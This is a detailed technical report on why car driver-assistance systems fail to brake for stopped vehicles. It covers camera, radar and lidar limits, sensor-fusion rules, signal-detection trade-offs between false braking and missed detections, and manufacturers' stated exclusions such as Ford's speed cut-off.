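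Too much light can also impair detection. Feldman and colleagues fitted a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights and filmed it with a Tesla's front camera. With the lights off, common detection networks detected the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights flashing, the score repeatedly fell below 0.4 and reached 0.03 in one frame. In another recording, the score rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, in step with the flashes. A car doing 70 mph travels 24 m during each of these cycles. Three tracking programs did not compensate for the drops in confidence.

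The effect appeared mainly in the dark and depended on the lights. In one test with red and blue lights, a network's confidence score for the car was below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames, while with blue lights alone the score rarely dropped. The researchers used open-source networks because they had no access to Tesla's, so the experiments show a possible cause of crashes into emergency vehicles but don't establish that it caused any. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded wrongly to flashing emergency lights.

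### Odd angles and rare shapes

A vehicle in plain view can still look unlike anything in the training pictures. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) rotated computer models of familiar objects and found that image classifiers often misidentified them in unusual positions. When the researchers compared misidentified images of a school bus with about 1,300 training pictures of school buses, even the closest matches mostly showed the bus in a different position. The classifier misidentified soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, only 4 to 5 percent of the time. One would expect this kind of failure with an overturned truck, because its roof or underside would face the camera. Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, but overturned trucks are still rare in driving data.

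Less extreme angles can also cause camera errors. When Perez and colleagues turned the target car away from its standard heading, their camera detected it less often at 100 to 150 m and estimated its distance incorrectly at closer range.

Driving datasets contain few unusual obstacles because these are rare in ordinary driving. *CODA* (2022) collects objects that block the road and are either of an unusual type or an unusual example of a common one. Finding them meant searching three large driving datasets, since most of the scenes came from well-regulated urban areas.

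*WorkIng* (2026) measured how much the choice of training data matters in highway work zones. By day, a camera network scored 37 percent mean average precision when trained on work zones and 11 percent when trained on general driving data. At night, the scores were 33 and 7 percent. The general data was recorded with a similar set of sensors, so unfamiliar scenes probably account for much of the gap. However, all the work-zone recordings came from a single highway corridor, which gave the networks trained there an advantage.

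### Three ways to combine the sensors

Sensor fusion combines radar and camera data into one estimate of what is ahead. The system needs a rule for when the two disagree. It can require both sensors to report a vehicle before it brakes, as Tesla's did at the time of the Culver City crash, accept a report from either, or weigh the reports by how reliable each one is.

As an invented example, suppose a camera detects 90 percent of stopped vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of harmless structures for vehicles, while a radar detects 80 percent and mistakes 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sensors make the same mistake is the product of their separate chances of making it.

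| Rule | Stopped vehicles missed | False alarms per 1,000 harmless structures |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 10 |
| Radar alone | 20% | 100 |
| Both must agree | 28% | 1 |
| Either is enough | 2% | 109 |

Requiring both sensors to agree produces a tenth as many false alarms as using the camera alone, but nearly three times as many misses. Accepting a detection from either sensor almost eliminates misses, but the car would react to about one harmless structure in nine.

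A weighted rule starts from the odds that a stationary object is a vehicle and multiplies them by the strength of each piece of evidence. If one such object in 100 is a vehicle, the odds start at 1 to 99. A camera detection is 90 times as likely for a vehicle as for a structure, so it multiplies the odds by 90. A radar detection multiplies them by 8. With both detections, the probability that the object is a vehicle is 88 percent. If only the camera detects a vehicle, the missing radar detection lowers the probability to 17 percent. A system that brakes when the probability is above 50 percent would therefore act the same as one that requires both sensors to agree.

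The weighted rule becomes more useful when the camera outputs a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. A sharp, close image that looks like a car's rear might be 2,000 times as likely to come from a vehicle as from a structure. The probability that the object is a vehicle would then be 82 percent even without a radar detection, so the system could brake where the agreement rule would not.

How much weight each sensor should get also depends on the conditions, since a camera is less reliable at night than by day. *SARFusion* (2026), which combines a camera with lidar, handles this by making three sets of detections, one from each sensor and one from both together. Another network learns which set to rely on in a given scene.

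Some fusion methods depend on one sensor even without an explicit rule that the sensors must agree. RICCARDO detects objects with the camera, then uses radar to correct their distances. If the camera misses an object, the radar can hardly help. That may be why adding radar raised the night score only from 40 to 45 percent, well short of the camera's daytime score.

### Why errors are not independent

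The multiplication in the table is valid only if the two sensors' misses are independent. In practice, some vehicles are hard for both to detect. Darkness does not affect radar, but a car that has crashed at night may be both unlit and at an angle to the road. The angle weakens its radar echo and also makes it harder for the camera to recognize.

Suppose that one stopped vehicle in ten is like this, and that the camera misses 55 percent of these hard cases and the radar 65 percent. Among the other nine, the camera misses 5 percent and the radar 15 percent. The averages are still 10 and 20 percent, as in the table. But a system that accepts a detection from either sensor misses 4.3 percent of all stopped vehicles, more than twice the 2 percent expected if the sensors' misses were independent. A system that requires both sensors to agree misses 26 percent overall, slightly less than it would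 if the misses were independent, but it misses 84 percent of the hard cases. A test with well-lit cars parked squarely in the lane would not reveal how often either system misses the hard cases.

Misses in successive camera frames are not independent either. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The moving car's tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row, and the paper calculates that five more misses would lead to a crash. If the camera had an independent 30 percent chance of missing the vehicle in each frame, nine misses in a row would happen about once in 50,000 sequences. But if the camera misses an unlit vehicle because the image is too dark, the next frame will probably be too dark as well.

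Tests with pedestrian dummies suggest that using both a camera and radar can help at night. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, found that most of the cars it tested did worse in the dark. The best performers at night, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, used both sensors, although the benefit of radar varied across the small sample. A Volkswagen Taos with radar alone did about as well in the dark as by day, when it was the worst performer. Pedestrians reflect radar more weakly than cars do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stopped vehicles.

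### Tesla's move to cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America starting with deliveries in May 2021, according to the announcement quoted by Electrek. The Model S and Model X followed in February 2022 (Nedelea, 2022, *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X*). Tesla also stopped using some radars it had already installed, and its service page *Sensor* (2024) describes the radar on Model S cars from 2021 onward as "a non-functional part".

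Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, justified dropping radar by saying that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more bits per second than radar or lidar (quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*). This is true but a weak argument on its own. A picture of an unlit road has as many pixels as one taken at noon, while radar's much smaller data stream includes direct measurements of distance and speed.

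A better argument for removing radar is that it also removes the disagreements. In the invented example above, a system that required both sensors to agree would miss 28 percent of stopped vehicles, while the camera alone would miss 10 percent. But the camera alone would raise ten times as many false alarms unless it improved. Drivers did complain of phantom braking after the change, though complaints alone are not enough to establish that the missing radar was the cause.

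The first objections came from organizations that rate cars. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from the affected cars and that IIHS planned to remove its highest safety award. NHTSA stopped listing the cars as having forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB). They made these decisions because the hardware had changed, and IIHS was satisfied once it had tested the new version, according to Nedelea.

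Later results suggest that a camera-only car can pass standard tests. NHTSA reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* that the 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass its expanded set of driver-assistance tests. The car also passed the older tests of forward collision warning and crash-imminent braking. The remaining objection is that a camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to fall back on if darkness or glare blinds its cameras.

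### The case for lidar

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so each echo gives the position of a point in three dimensions. It supplies its own light and doesn't rely on motion to separate an object from its background. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, the rear of a car 150 m away could return about 40 points, all between the road and roof height. At the same distance, a sign 4.5 m above the sensor would appear about 17 beams above horizontal. Unlike a typical automotive radar, lidar can therefore separate the car from the sign at the distance where adaptive cruise control (ACC) has to decide.

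In WorkIng's highway work zones, a lidar network scored 78 percent at night and a camera network scored 33 percent. For the objects each network found, the average position error was 0.14 m with lidar and 0.87 m with the camera. The camera network was about as far behind by day, so darkness explains little of the gap. The greater problem was judging distance from images. The test used a high-resolution 128-beam lidar and covered only objects within 54 m.

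*TriLICT* (2026) isolates the effect of night better. It compared networks that label each pixel of a scene and scored them by how much their labels overlapped with the correct ones. At night, the best camera-only network scored 56 percent, and a network that also used lidar scored 74 percent. Switching between camera networks made much less difference than adding lidar. The survey *Multimodal Fusion and Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes that systems using radar still perform worse on parked vehicles than those that combine lidar and cameras, because radar's resolution is lower.

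Lidar networks still need good training data. In WorkIng, the lidar network's daytime score fell from 76 to 45 percent when it was trained on general driving data. The score of a network that combined lidar and camera fell from 75 to 8 percent, so the camera data seems to have made the result far worse than with lidar alone. Lidar also adds cost, and Wang and colleagues list the computing power it needs among its drawbacks.

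### Where production cars stand

Production cars still differ in their sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, many other manufacturers combine cameras with radar, and some models, including a number sold in China, add lidar. In 2025 the Chinese car outlet Dongchedi tested cars of all these types on a closed highway. It put 36 cars with their driver-assistance systems switched on through up to six staged hazards, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025). In one, the vehicle ahead left the lane and revealed a stopped car, and in another, an unlit car stood across two lanes at night.

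Many cars hit the unlit one. The two Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, had the best results overall. Each passed five of the six tests, including both of those. A Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of a truck at night. In the cut-out scenario, a Xiaomi SU7 began to brake, stopped braking for a moment, then braked again too late. Bridging News reports that 47 percent of the cars avoided the truck in the nighttime construction scene.

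The test is good evidence that cars with lidar can still fail and that cameras can detect an unlit car at night, but it is poor evidence for ranking the sensors. Each car attempted each scenario only once, critics said the conditions were poorly controlled, and the cars differed in software as well as hardware. Even within one brand, the Aito M7 passed the construction-truck test and the more sophisticated M9 failed it.

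Nighttime performance has improved, at least for pedestrians. In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA) found AEB completely ineffective at night. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA tested four newer cars, which together avoided 60 percent of nighttime collisions with a dummy, according to Carscoops. One of them, a Toyota Camry, avoided a collision in every nighttime test.

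Regulations and safety ratings are both becoming stricter. Driving Vision News (2026), an industry newsletter, reports that China will require AEB on new models from January 2027, with tests that include stationary vehicles. Perez and colleagues expect manufacturers to meet most of Euro NCAP's new requirements by tuning their control software, without buying more accurate sensors. That seems optimistic for night driving, given how badly their own camera performed in the dark, unless the software can learn to rely on the radar when the camera detects nothing.

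## The trade-off between false alarms and missed detections

Engineers must choose how much evidence a system needs before it brakes the car, however it combines radar and camera data. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers did much to develop, describes the resulting trade-off between misses and false alarms mathematically. It also explains why a detector that is almost always right can still be unusable in a car.

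### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the software scores every stationary object ahead by how much it resembles a stopped vehicle. Stopped vehicles usually score higher than harmless structures, but a car parked at an angle may score lower than a large metal sign. A graph of how often each score occurs in each group would therefore show two overlapping humps.

The system brakes when a score exceeds the threshold. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* calls the two correct outcomes hits (here, braking for a real vehicle) and correct rejections (not braking for a harmless structure). Any threshold within the overlap causes some misses and some false alarms. Researchers measure how well a detector separates the groups by *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the centers of the humps in standard deviations.

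Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from a system that never brakes to one that brakes for everything. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, so to get more hits without more false alarms, engineers need a sensor or program that better distinguishes real hazards from harmless objects.

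*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* includes such a curve for its prototype. The area under it is 0.898, which means that a randomly chosen real obstacle would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90 percent of the time. At the chosen threshold of 0.025, the system confirmed 99.4 percent of real obstacles. A threshold of 0.080 balanced the two errors better, but above 0.1 the share of real obstacles confirmed fell too fast for automatic emergency braking (AEB).

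At the chosen threshold, about 77 percent of the prototype's daytime confirmations were correct, compared with 27 percent in the evening. The paper attributes the difference to street lighting and reflective surfaces. But the percentage also depends on how many real obstacles the evening recordings contained. With fewer obstacles, a larger share of confirmations would be false alarms, even if the detector worked equally well.

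### One stopped vehicle among 50,000 echoes

On real roads, harmless structures vastly outnumber stopped vehicles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's radar picks up one ambiguous stationary echo per kilometer, and that the car comes up behind a stopped vehicle once every 50,000 km. Its detector rejects 99.9 percent of the harmless echoes and catches 95 percent of the stopped vehicles. In 100,000 km, the car would brake about 100 times for harmless structures and about twice for stopped vehicles, so only about 2 percent of its braking would be for a real vehicle.

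For a car to brake falsely only once in 100,000 km, its detector would have to reject 99.999 percent of harmless echoes. At that rate, a million cars each driving 20,000 km a year would still brake falsely a total of 200,000 times a year.

Engineers could reach the stricter figure by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more stopped vehicles. If both humps are bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has a *d′* of about 4.7. Raising its threshold until it brakes falsely once in 100,000 km would lower the share of stopped vehicles it detects from 95 to 68 percent. By the same method, the prototype's ROC curve corresponds to a *d′* of only about 1.8. If the prototype had to reject 99.999 percent of harmless objects, it would detect fewer than 1 percent of real obstacles.

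The scarcity of real hazards also makes published false-alarm rates hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues simulated vehicles crossing the path of a car equipped with their last-resort brake. The car braked in 799 of 71,497 trials where no braking was necessary, or 1.12 percent. If a car met one such situation per kilometer, it would brake falsely 1,120 times in 100,000 km. Vehicles cross a car's path much less often than the car passes a sign, so the real number would be lower, but the percentage alone isn't enough to calculate it.

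### Choosing the best threshold

The best threshold depends on how common hazards are and how harmful each kind of error is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling into the rain is a miss. Where it rarely rains, cycling makes sense even under fairly dark clouds, unless getting wet that day would be a disaster.

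*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) applies the same reasoning to cars. If *P* is the probability of a collision, doing nothing has an average cost of *P* × *C*(miss), and an alarm has an average cost of (1 − *P*) × *C*(false alarm). The alarm is worthwhile when

*P* > *C*(false alarm) / [*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)].

In the paper's example, a missed detection is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the system should act when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

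That probability already takes into account how rare hazards are. Engineers can also express the rule as the strength of evidence they need from the sensors. The system should brake when the sensor data are more than

(harmless objects / real hazards) × *C*(false alarm) / *C*(miss)

times as likely to come from a stopped vehicle as from a harmless structure. In the invented example, there are 50,000 harmless echoes for each stopped vehicle. With a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, the evidence would have to favor a vehicle by 5,000 to 1.

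*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the formula for the best threshold when both errors count equally. For the invented detector, which has a *d′* of 4.7, that threshold is ln(50,000)/*d′*, or about 2.3 standard deviations, above the midpoint between the humps. The table extends this to cases where the errors count unequally, using the same detector.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false braking | False brakings in 100,000 km | Stopped vehicles caught |
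|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 53% |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 72% |
| 100 times | 12 | 85% |
| 1,000 times | 70 | 94% |

When the system misses a stopped vehicle, the driver usually brakes anyway, so the average miss is much less harmful than a crash. Suppose a fatal crash is 10,000 times as bad as a false braking. If drivers brake in time in 99 cases out of 100, the average miss is only 100 times as bad, which justifies a higher threshold than the severity of a crash alone would suggest. But a threshold suited to an attentive driver is too high for one who has stopped watching the road, and the NTSB has repeatedly found such inattention in its investigations of partial automation.

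Developers can get a system unsuited to real roads if they give false alarms and missed detections the wrong weights. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an emergency brake for a simulated driving competition. With its initial settings, the brake responded at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked falsely in 29 of 46 drives without one. This was acceptable under the competition's scoring rules because a rear-end hit from another car did not reduce the score to zero, and a car could get full credit for progress after 80 percent of the recorded distance. Drivers would be unlikely to accept a car that brakes unnecessarily on more than half of its trips.

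### Why speed makes the decision harder

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a faster car has to start braking much farther from the object. The table compares gentle braking at 3 m/s² with emergency braking at 1 g. It also gives the width of a stopped car in the example camera's image (52-degree field of view) at the last point where braking could still avoid a collision.

| Speed | Gentle braking distance | Width in image | Emergency braking distance | Width in image |
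|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 53 m | 44 pixels | 16 m | 145 pixels |
| 55 mph | 101 m | 23 pixels | 31 m | 77 pixels |
| 75 mph | 187 m | 13 pixels | 57 m | 41 pixels |

Gentle braking from 40 mph can start as close to a stopped car as emergency braking from 75 mph. Gentle braking from 75 mph has to start when the car is 13 pixels wide and the whole lane covers about one degree of the radar's view. Suppose the detector's *d′* is 4.7 at 57 m and 3 at 187 m. With a threshold that allows one false alarm in 100,000 km, it would catch 68 percent of stopped vehicles at 57 m and 10 percent at 187 m. This helps explain why a manufacturer might make adaptive cruise control (ACC) ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, as Ford does above 65 mph.

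High speed also makes it harder to tell whether the driver needs help. Swerving 3 m sideways around a stopped car takes about 1.5 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², regardless of how fast the driver is going. At 40 mph, emergency braking can start as late as 0.9 seconds before impact and still prevent the collision, and by then it is too late to swerve. At 75 mph, braking has to start 1.7 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver might still be about to change lanes. A system that brakes early enough to prevent every crash will therefore sometimes brake for a driver who has the situation under control.

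A system that waits for better evidence before braking can still prevent most of the harm. The NTSB calculated that a car at 62 mph could avoid a stationary vehicle by braking at 1 g from 146 feet (45 m) away. A car at 74 mph that began braking at the same distance would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. A 2020 study by Doecke and others, cited by the NTSB, put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph. The estimate assumes a dry, level road, but it gives engineers a good reason to design systems that brake late and hard when long-range detections are unreliable.

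### Warnings, gentle braking and emergency braking

Engineers should set a separate threshold for each action, because a false warning does much less harm than false emergency braking. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, only 6.2 percent of drivers braked after a false warning, while more than two-thirds took their foot off the accelerator. If a miss does ten times as much harm as false emergency braking, and a false warning does a tenth as much, the car should brake at a collision probability of 9 percent but warn at 1 percent. The warning threshold should be somewhat higher if drivers often fail to respond, because a warning alone doesn't slow the car.

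Railway engineers face a similar choice with automatic trains. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a proposed limit of one false emergency braking per 10,000 hours, or one per million kilometers at 100 km/h. The limit for the horn can be much looser because a false blast does not hold up traffic, although people living near the line may object. The horn can also warn pedestrians beyond the train's stopping distance, so the paper suggests that different detection systems may suit the horn and the brakes.

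Manufacturers tune AEB for an extremely low false-positive rate because sudden braking is frightening and dangerous, and they accept more missed detections as a result. *Vision Zero* (2019), from Mobileye, proposes braking that starts earlier and builds up gradually, so that a false alarm would neither jolt the driver nor surprise the car behind. The paper argues that manufacturers could then lower the threshold for braking and miss fewer vehicles with the same hardware.

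Each false alarm does indeed less harm when the braking is gentle, but gentle braking would cause many more of them because it has to begin farther away. In the invented example, detecting 68 percent of stopped vehicles at 187 m would cause about 570 needless slowdowns in 100,000 km, while detecting the same share at 57 m would cause one false emergency braking. Drivers might tolerate an occasional slight slowdown, but probably not one every 175 km. Gentle braking is also less essential, since the driver and AEB can still respond if ACC does nothing. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably set a high threshold for ACC even though its false alarms are mild.

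Pan and colleagues chose a high threshold for a different reason. They designed their emergency brake as a backup and expect the main driving system to deal with any crossing vehicle that stays visible for several scans, so they accepted that the brake would miss some crossing collisions. The brake responded in 26,276 of the 34,663 that it could have avoided, or 76 percent. When the car ahead braked, it missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But that simulation contained 18 cases where no braking was necessary, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

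### What false alarms cost

The most direct danger of false braking is a rear-end crash. Suppose a car at 75 mph brakes at 1 g for one second because of a false alarm. A driver half a second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², would avoid a collision by less than 10 cm. If the car in front braked at 3 m/s² instead, the following driver would still have about 14 m left when starting to brake. At a two-second following distance, even the harder braking would leave plenty of room.

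Much less is known about how often such crashes happen. In its response to petitions against the US braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA says there is too little data to quantify how often false braking occurs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, had submitted a simulation of one required pedestrian test in which the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, and argued that a driver behind could not react that fast. NHTSA replied that the simulation showed what might happen after false braking, but did not show that the rule would cause more of it. Manufacturers have nevertheless recalled cars because false braking could increase the risk of rear-end crashes.

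False alarms can also make people ignore real ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of workplace alarms usually set very low thresholds to avoid missing a critical event. Most of the resulting alarms are false, so operators begin to trust the system less and respond more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

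In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) played dashcam clips to young licensed drivers and asked them to locate hazards as quickly as possible. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and the warning sound was sometimes missing but never false. The sound helped drivers respond faster, especially when it came half a second before the hazard appeared. In the second experiment, half the clips contained no hazard and some of the warnings were false. Drivers got no benefit from the sound, even in the group whose warnings were right 80 percent of the time.

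This suggests that false alarms do more harm than missing warnings, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Drivers heard at least 20 false alarms in one session, and they were watching closely enough to locate 93 percent of the hazards. A distracted driver might have benefited more from the warnings. Drivers evidently do not ignore all imperfect warnings, either. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which warnings sped up braking despite a false-alarm rate above 20 percent, and studies of police reports in which forward collision warning (FCW) reduced crashes.

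A driver who finds false braking intolerable may switch the system off, and it will then miss every later hazard. In the invented example, a threshold that allows 100 false brakings in 100,000 km catches 95 percent of stopped vehicles, while one that allows only one catches 68 percent. If the additional false alarms led 28 percent of drivers to switch the system off, the lower threshold would no longer catch more vehicles across the fleet. Song and Wolfe did not measure how many people would do this. The effect also depends on whether the system stays off. The NTSB reports that AEB in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E comes back on each time the driver restarts the car, so an annoyed driver would have to keep disabling it.

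### Whether better sensors remove the trade-off

Manufacturers and NHTSA disagree about whether stricter AEB requirements must cause more false braking. The Alliance argued that with current technology, making a system sensitive enough to pass would also make it detect obstacles that do not exist. Toyota added that high test speeds would force AEB to activate earlier, when it is harder to predict what other drivers will do. NHTSA called these risks speculative and described false braking as an engineering failure that manufacturers can avoid with good design, for example by using redundant sensors or updating the assessment as the car gets closer.

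NHTSA is right that reducing one error does not have to increase the other. In the invented example, raising *d′* from 4.7 to 5.9 would cut false brakings from 100 to one per 100,000 km while the system still caught 95 percent of stopped vehicles. Better software can provide some of this improvement without new sensors. Most of the false braking by the competition entry in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* was for cars parked along the curb, because the corners of the boxes it drew around them extended into the moving car's path. Trimming the boxes would address that error directly, whereas a higher threshold would also prevent some correct braking.

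But engineers still have to choose a threshold for the improved system. With a *d′* of 5.9, they could keep the 95 percent hit rate, or reduce false braking to once per million kilometers and detect 88 percent of stopped vehicles. They could avoid this choice only if the two humps no longer overlapped, which is unlikely while some stopped vehicles are unlit or at odd angles. The system can update its assessment with better evidence as the car approaches, but at 75 mph every additional half second leaves 17 m less for braking.

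Better test results do not settle the dispute either, because they don't measure false alarms. NHTSA cites IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary target at 70 km/h. Between the 2023 and 2024 model years, the share of vehicles that avoided it in every run rose from 10 to 56 percent. Manufacturers could have achieved this with better perception, a lower braking threshold or both, and only false-braking rates on ordinary roads would show which.

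Neither side has produced those rates. NHTSA's cost-benefit analysis assumed that false braking would remain as common as in current cars. That is still untested, but the agency considers the rule worthwhile even if the assumption is wrong, because it estimates the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to delay the rule and asked for data on false braking.

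To show with 95 percent confidence that a system brakes falsely less than once per 100,000 km, testers would have to drive about 300,000 km without a single false braking. If a software update then changed the threshold, they would have to start again.

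## What manufacturers say their systems will ignore

Some manufacturers have stated in writing which stopped vehicles their cars will not brake for. Ford gave a detailed explanation to US investigators after two fatal crashes in 2024. Owner's manuals from other companies describe similar exclusions, but it is often hard to tell whether a warning describes how the software works or is only a legal precaution.

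### Ford's speed cut-off

Above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have detected only while stationary. Ford told the NTSB that the system might otherwise mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that sudden braking without cause would affect surrounding traffic. Ford also cited "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection" at long range.

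Above Ford's cut-off, ACC does not respond to a stopped car, however close it is and however clearly the camera shows it. With a high confidence threshold, the car would still brake if the evidence were strong enough. Ford's rule prevents a whole class of false alarms, but it also discards good detections.

Below the cut-off, ACC can slow for a stopped vehicle if the system identifies it as a hazard with enough confidence. It may still fail to respond during a sudden lane change, depending on the car's speed, its distance from the stopped vehicle and how quickly the car is turning.

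NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives a lower cut-off. The agency says Ford designed ACC not to respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more. Since 62 mph is about 100 km/h, Ford may have set the limit in metric units. The NTSB's figure could reflect rounding, a different software version or the dashboard speed, which often reads slightly high. The discrepancy matters little for the two fatal crashes, since both cars were going faster than 70 mph, but the two accounts differ on whether ACC could respond to a stationary object at 63 mph.

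Ford's owner's manual did not mention the cut-off at either speed. It gave the accurate but much less specific warning that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so a driver could have both hands off the wheel at a speed where ACC would not slow for a stopped car. In a letter to NHTSA, Ford (2021) had described clear communication to the driver as a recurring theme of its Level 2 features.

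The manual listed no such cut-off for automatic emergency braking (AEB). According to the manual, AEB could detect moving and stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum. The warnings covered vehicles without tail lights at night, but not stopped vehicles in general. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of radar-camera AEB to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the crashes, including high speed and darkness. At 70 mph on a dark highway, ACC would ignore a stopped car by design, and AEB would probably not brake for it either.

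The windshield camera helps Ford's ACC detect stopped vehicles. According to *Adaptive Cruise Control*, a set of slides that Ford gave NHTSA in 2021, ACC keeps working when dirt blocks the camera but becomes less capable of detecting stopped vehicles. If dirt blocks the front radar, ACC becomes unavailable. The dashboard messages in the slides warn that the camera is unavailable or has low visibility, but they don't mention stopped vehicles.

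Ford's reason for the cut-off is plausible, but the company gave the NTSB no false-alarm rates to support the choice of speed, such as how often the car would brake for bridges if the cut-off were 75 mph or if there were none. In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for the engineering justification for any speed thresholds, the alternatives Ford had considered, and its assessment of how well drivers understood the system's limits. Ford (2025) replied that August and amended some answers in September, but the cover letter to the amendments does not explain the choice of speed.

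The same model had phantom braking, so a speed cut-off for stationary vehicles evidently does not prevent all false braking. In *Unintended Deceleration Without A Vehicle In Front When Using Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), Ford told dealers that some 2021–2024 Mach-Es slowed down with nothing ahead. Ford suspected that the front bumper was affecting the signals of both corner radars, so bridges and signs were not necessarily the cause. It instructed dealers to cover the bumper's open ends with aluminum foil tape.

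### Exclusions in other owner's manuals

The manuals of four other brands range from saying the system ignores all stopped vehicles to warning about particular situations. Mopar, the parts and service brand of Ram's parent company, covers a 2022 Ram in *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*. Of the two Volvo Cars pages, *Radar sensor* is from a 2013 manual for the S60, and *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations* is from a recent manual for the V60. The Suzuki Baleno manual is on ManualsLib, and Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* covers the current Model 3.

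| Car | Function | Stated response to a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 (2013) | ACC | Does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles |
| Ram (2022) | ACC | Does not react to stationary vehicles |
| Volvo V60 (recent) | ACC | Stops below 44 mph; above that, does not slow |
| Tesla Model 3 (current) | ACC | May not brake after a cut-out, especially above 50 mph |
| Suzuki Baleno | Radar-based system | May not detect stopped or very slow vehicles |

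Ram's exclusion has no speed threshold, but like Ford's, it covers stopped vehicles that the system has not detected moving. Mopar gives the example of a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. ACC will treat the stopped vehicle as a stationary object because it "did not previously detect movement from it". It would presumably not do so if the Ram had followed that vehicle to a halt.

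Volvo Cars tells V60 drivers much more than Ford told Mach-E drivers. Above 70 km/h (44 mph), adaptive cruise control (ACC) does not treat a stopped vehicle as one to follow and tries to maintain the set speed. The driver has to brake or steer, although the car's separate safety functions may still warn or intervene. Below 3 mph, ACC may switch off if it cannot tell whether the object ahead is a stopped vehicle or something like a speed bump.

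The cut-off speed roughly indicates how far ahead the system must be able to identify a stopped car. Braking at 3.5 m/s², the ISO limit for ACC at higher speeds, a car needs 54 m to stop from Volvo's cut-off of 44 mph, 110 m from 62 mph and 121 m from 65 mph. Volvo's system therefore has to identify a stopped car at only about half the distance that Ford's does. Volvo's lower cut-off may reflect gentler braking or a lower tolerance for false alarms rather than worse sensors.

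Suzuki's manual describes both missed vehicles and false activations on the same page. The radar may fail to detect a stopped vehicle, a car carrier or a truck with a low back. It may also mistake a pedestrian bridge, an overpass or a road sign for a vehicle and activate the system. The page does not give the frequency of either error.

Tesla also covers both errors, though its list of false triggers is less specific. ACC in the Model 3 may slow for objects that do not exist or are not in the car's lane. In Australia, Tesla warned owners about using cruise control in tunnels after complaints of phantom braking there, and called the problem a "known-limitation", according to Chesterton (2025). The warning does not establish that the car mistook a fixed structure in the tunnel for a vehicle.

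The wording also varies between markets. In one edition of the Model X manual, Tesla's *Assisted Driving Limitations and Warnings* adds traffic cones, tires and warning triangles to the objects that ACC may not detect. This matters because drivers in many countries have to put a triangle on the road behind a broken-down car.

### Tesla's agreement rule for emergency braking

The warnings in Tesla's manuals above concern ACC. After the 2018 Culver City crash, Tesla told the NTSB that AEB in the Model S involved would brake only if the radar and the camera agreed.

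Even with a strong radar echo from the parked fire truck, automatic emergency braking (AEB) would not have activated until the camera also recognized a vehicle. Like any rule that requires sensors to agree, this reduced false braking but increased missed detections.

Ford describes its AEB in similar but less exact terms, saying that it requires a high level of confidence from the combined radar and camera data. This could mean that both sensors must agree or that the software weighs their data together. Ford's forward collision warning (FCW) can respond to radar alone if the object is moving, which implies that even a warning about a stopped vehicle needs support from the camera.

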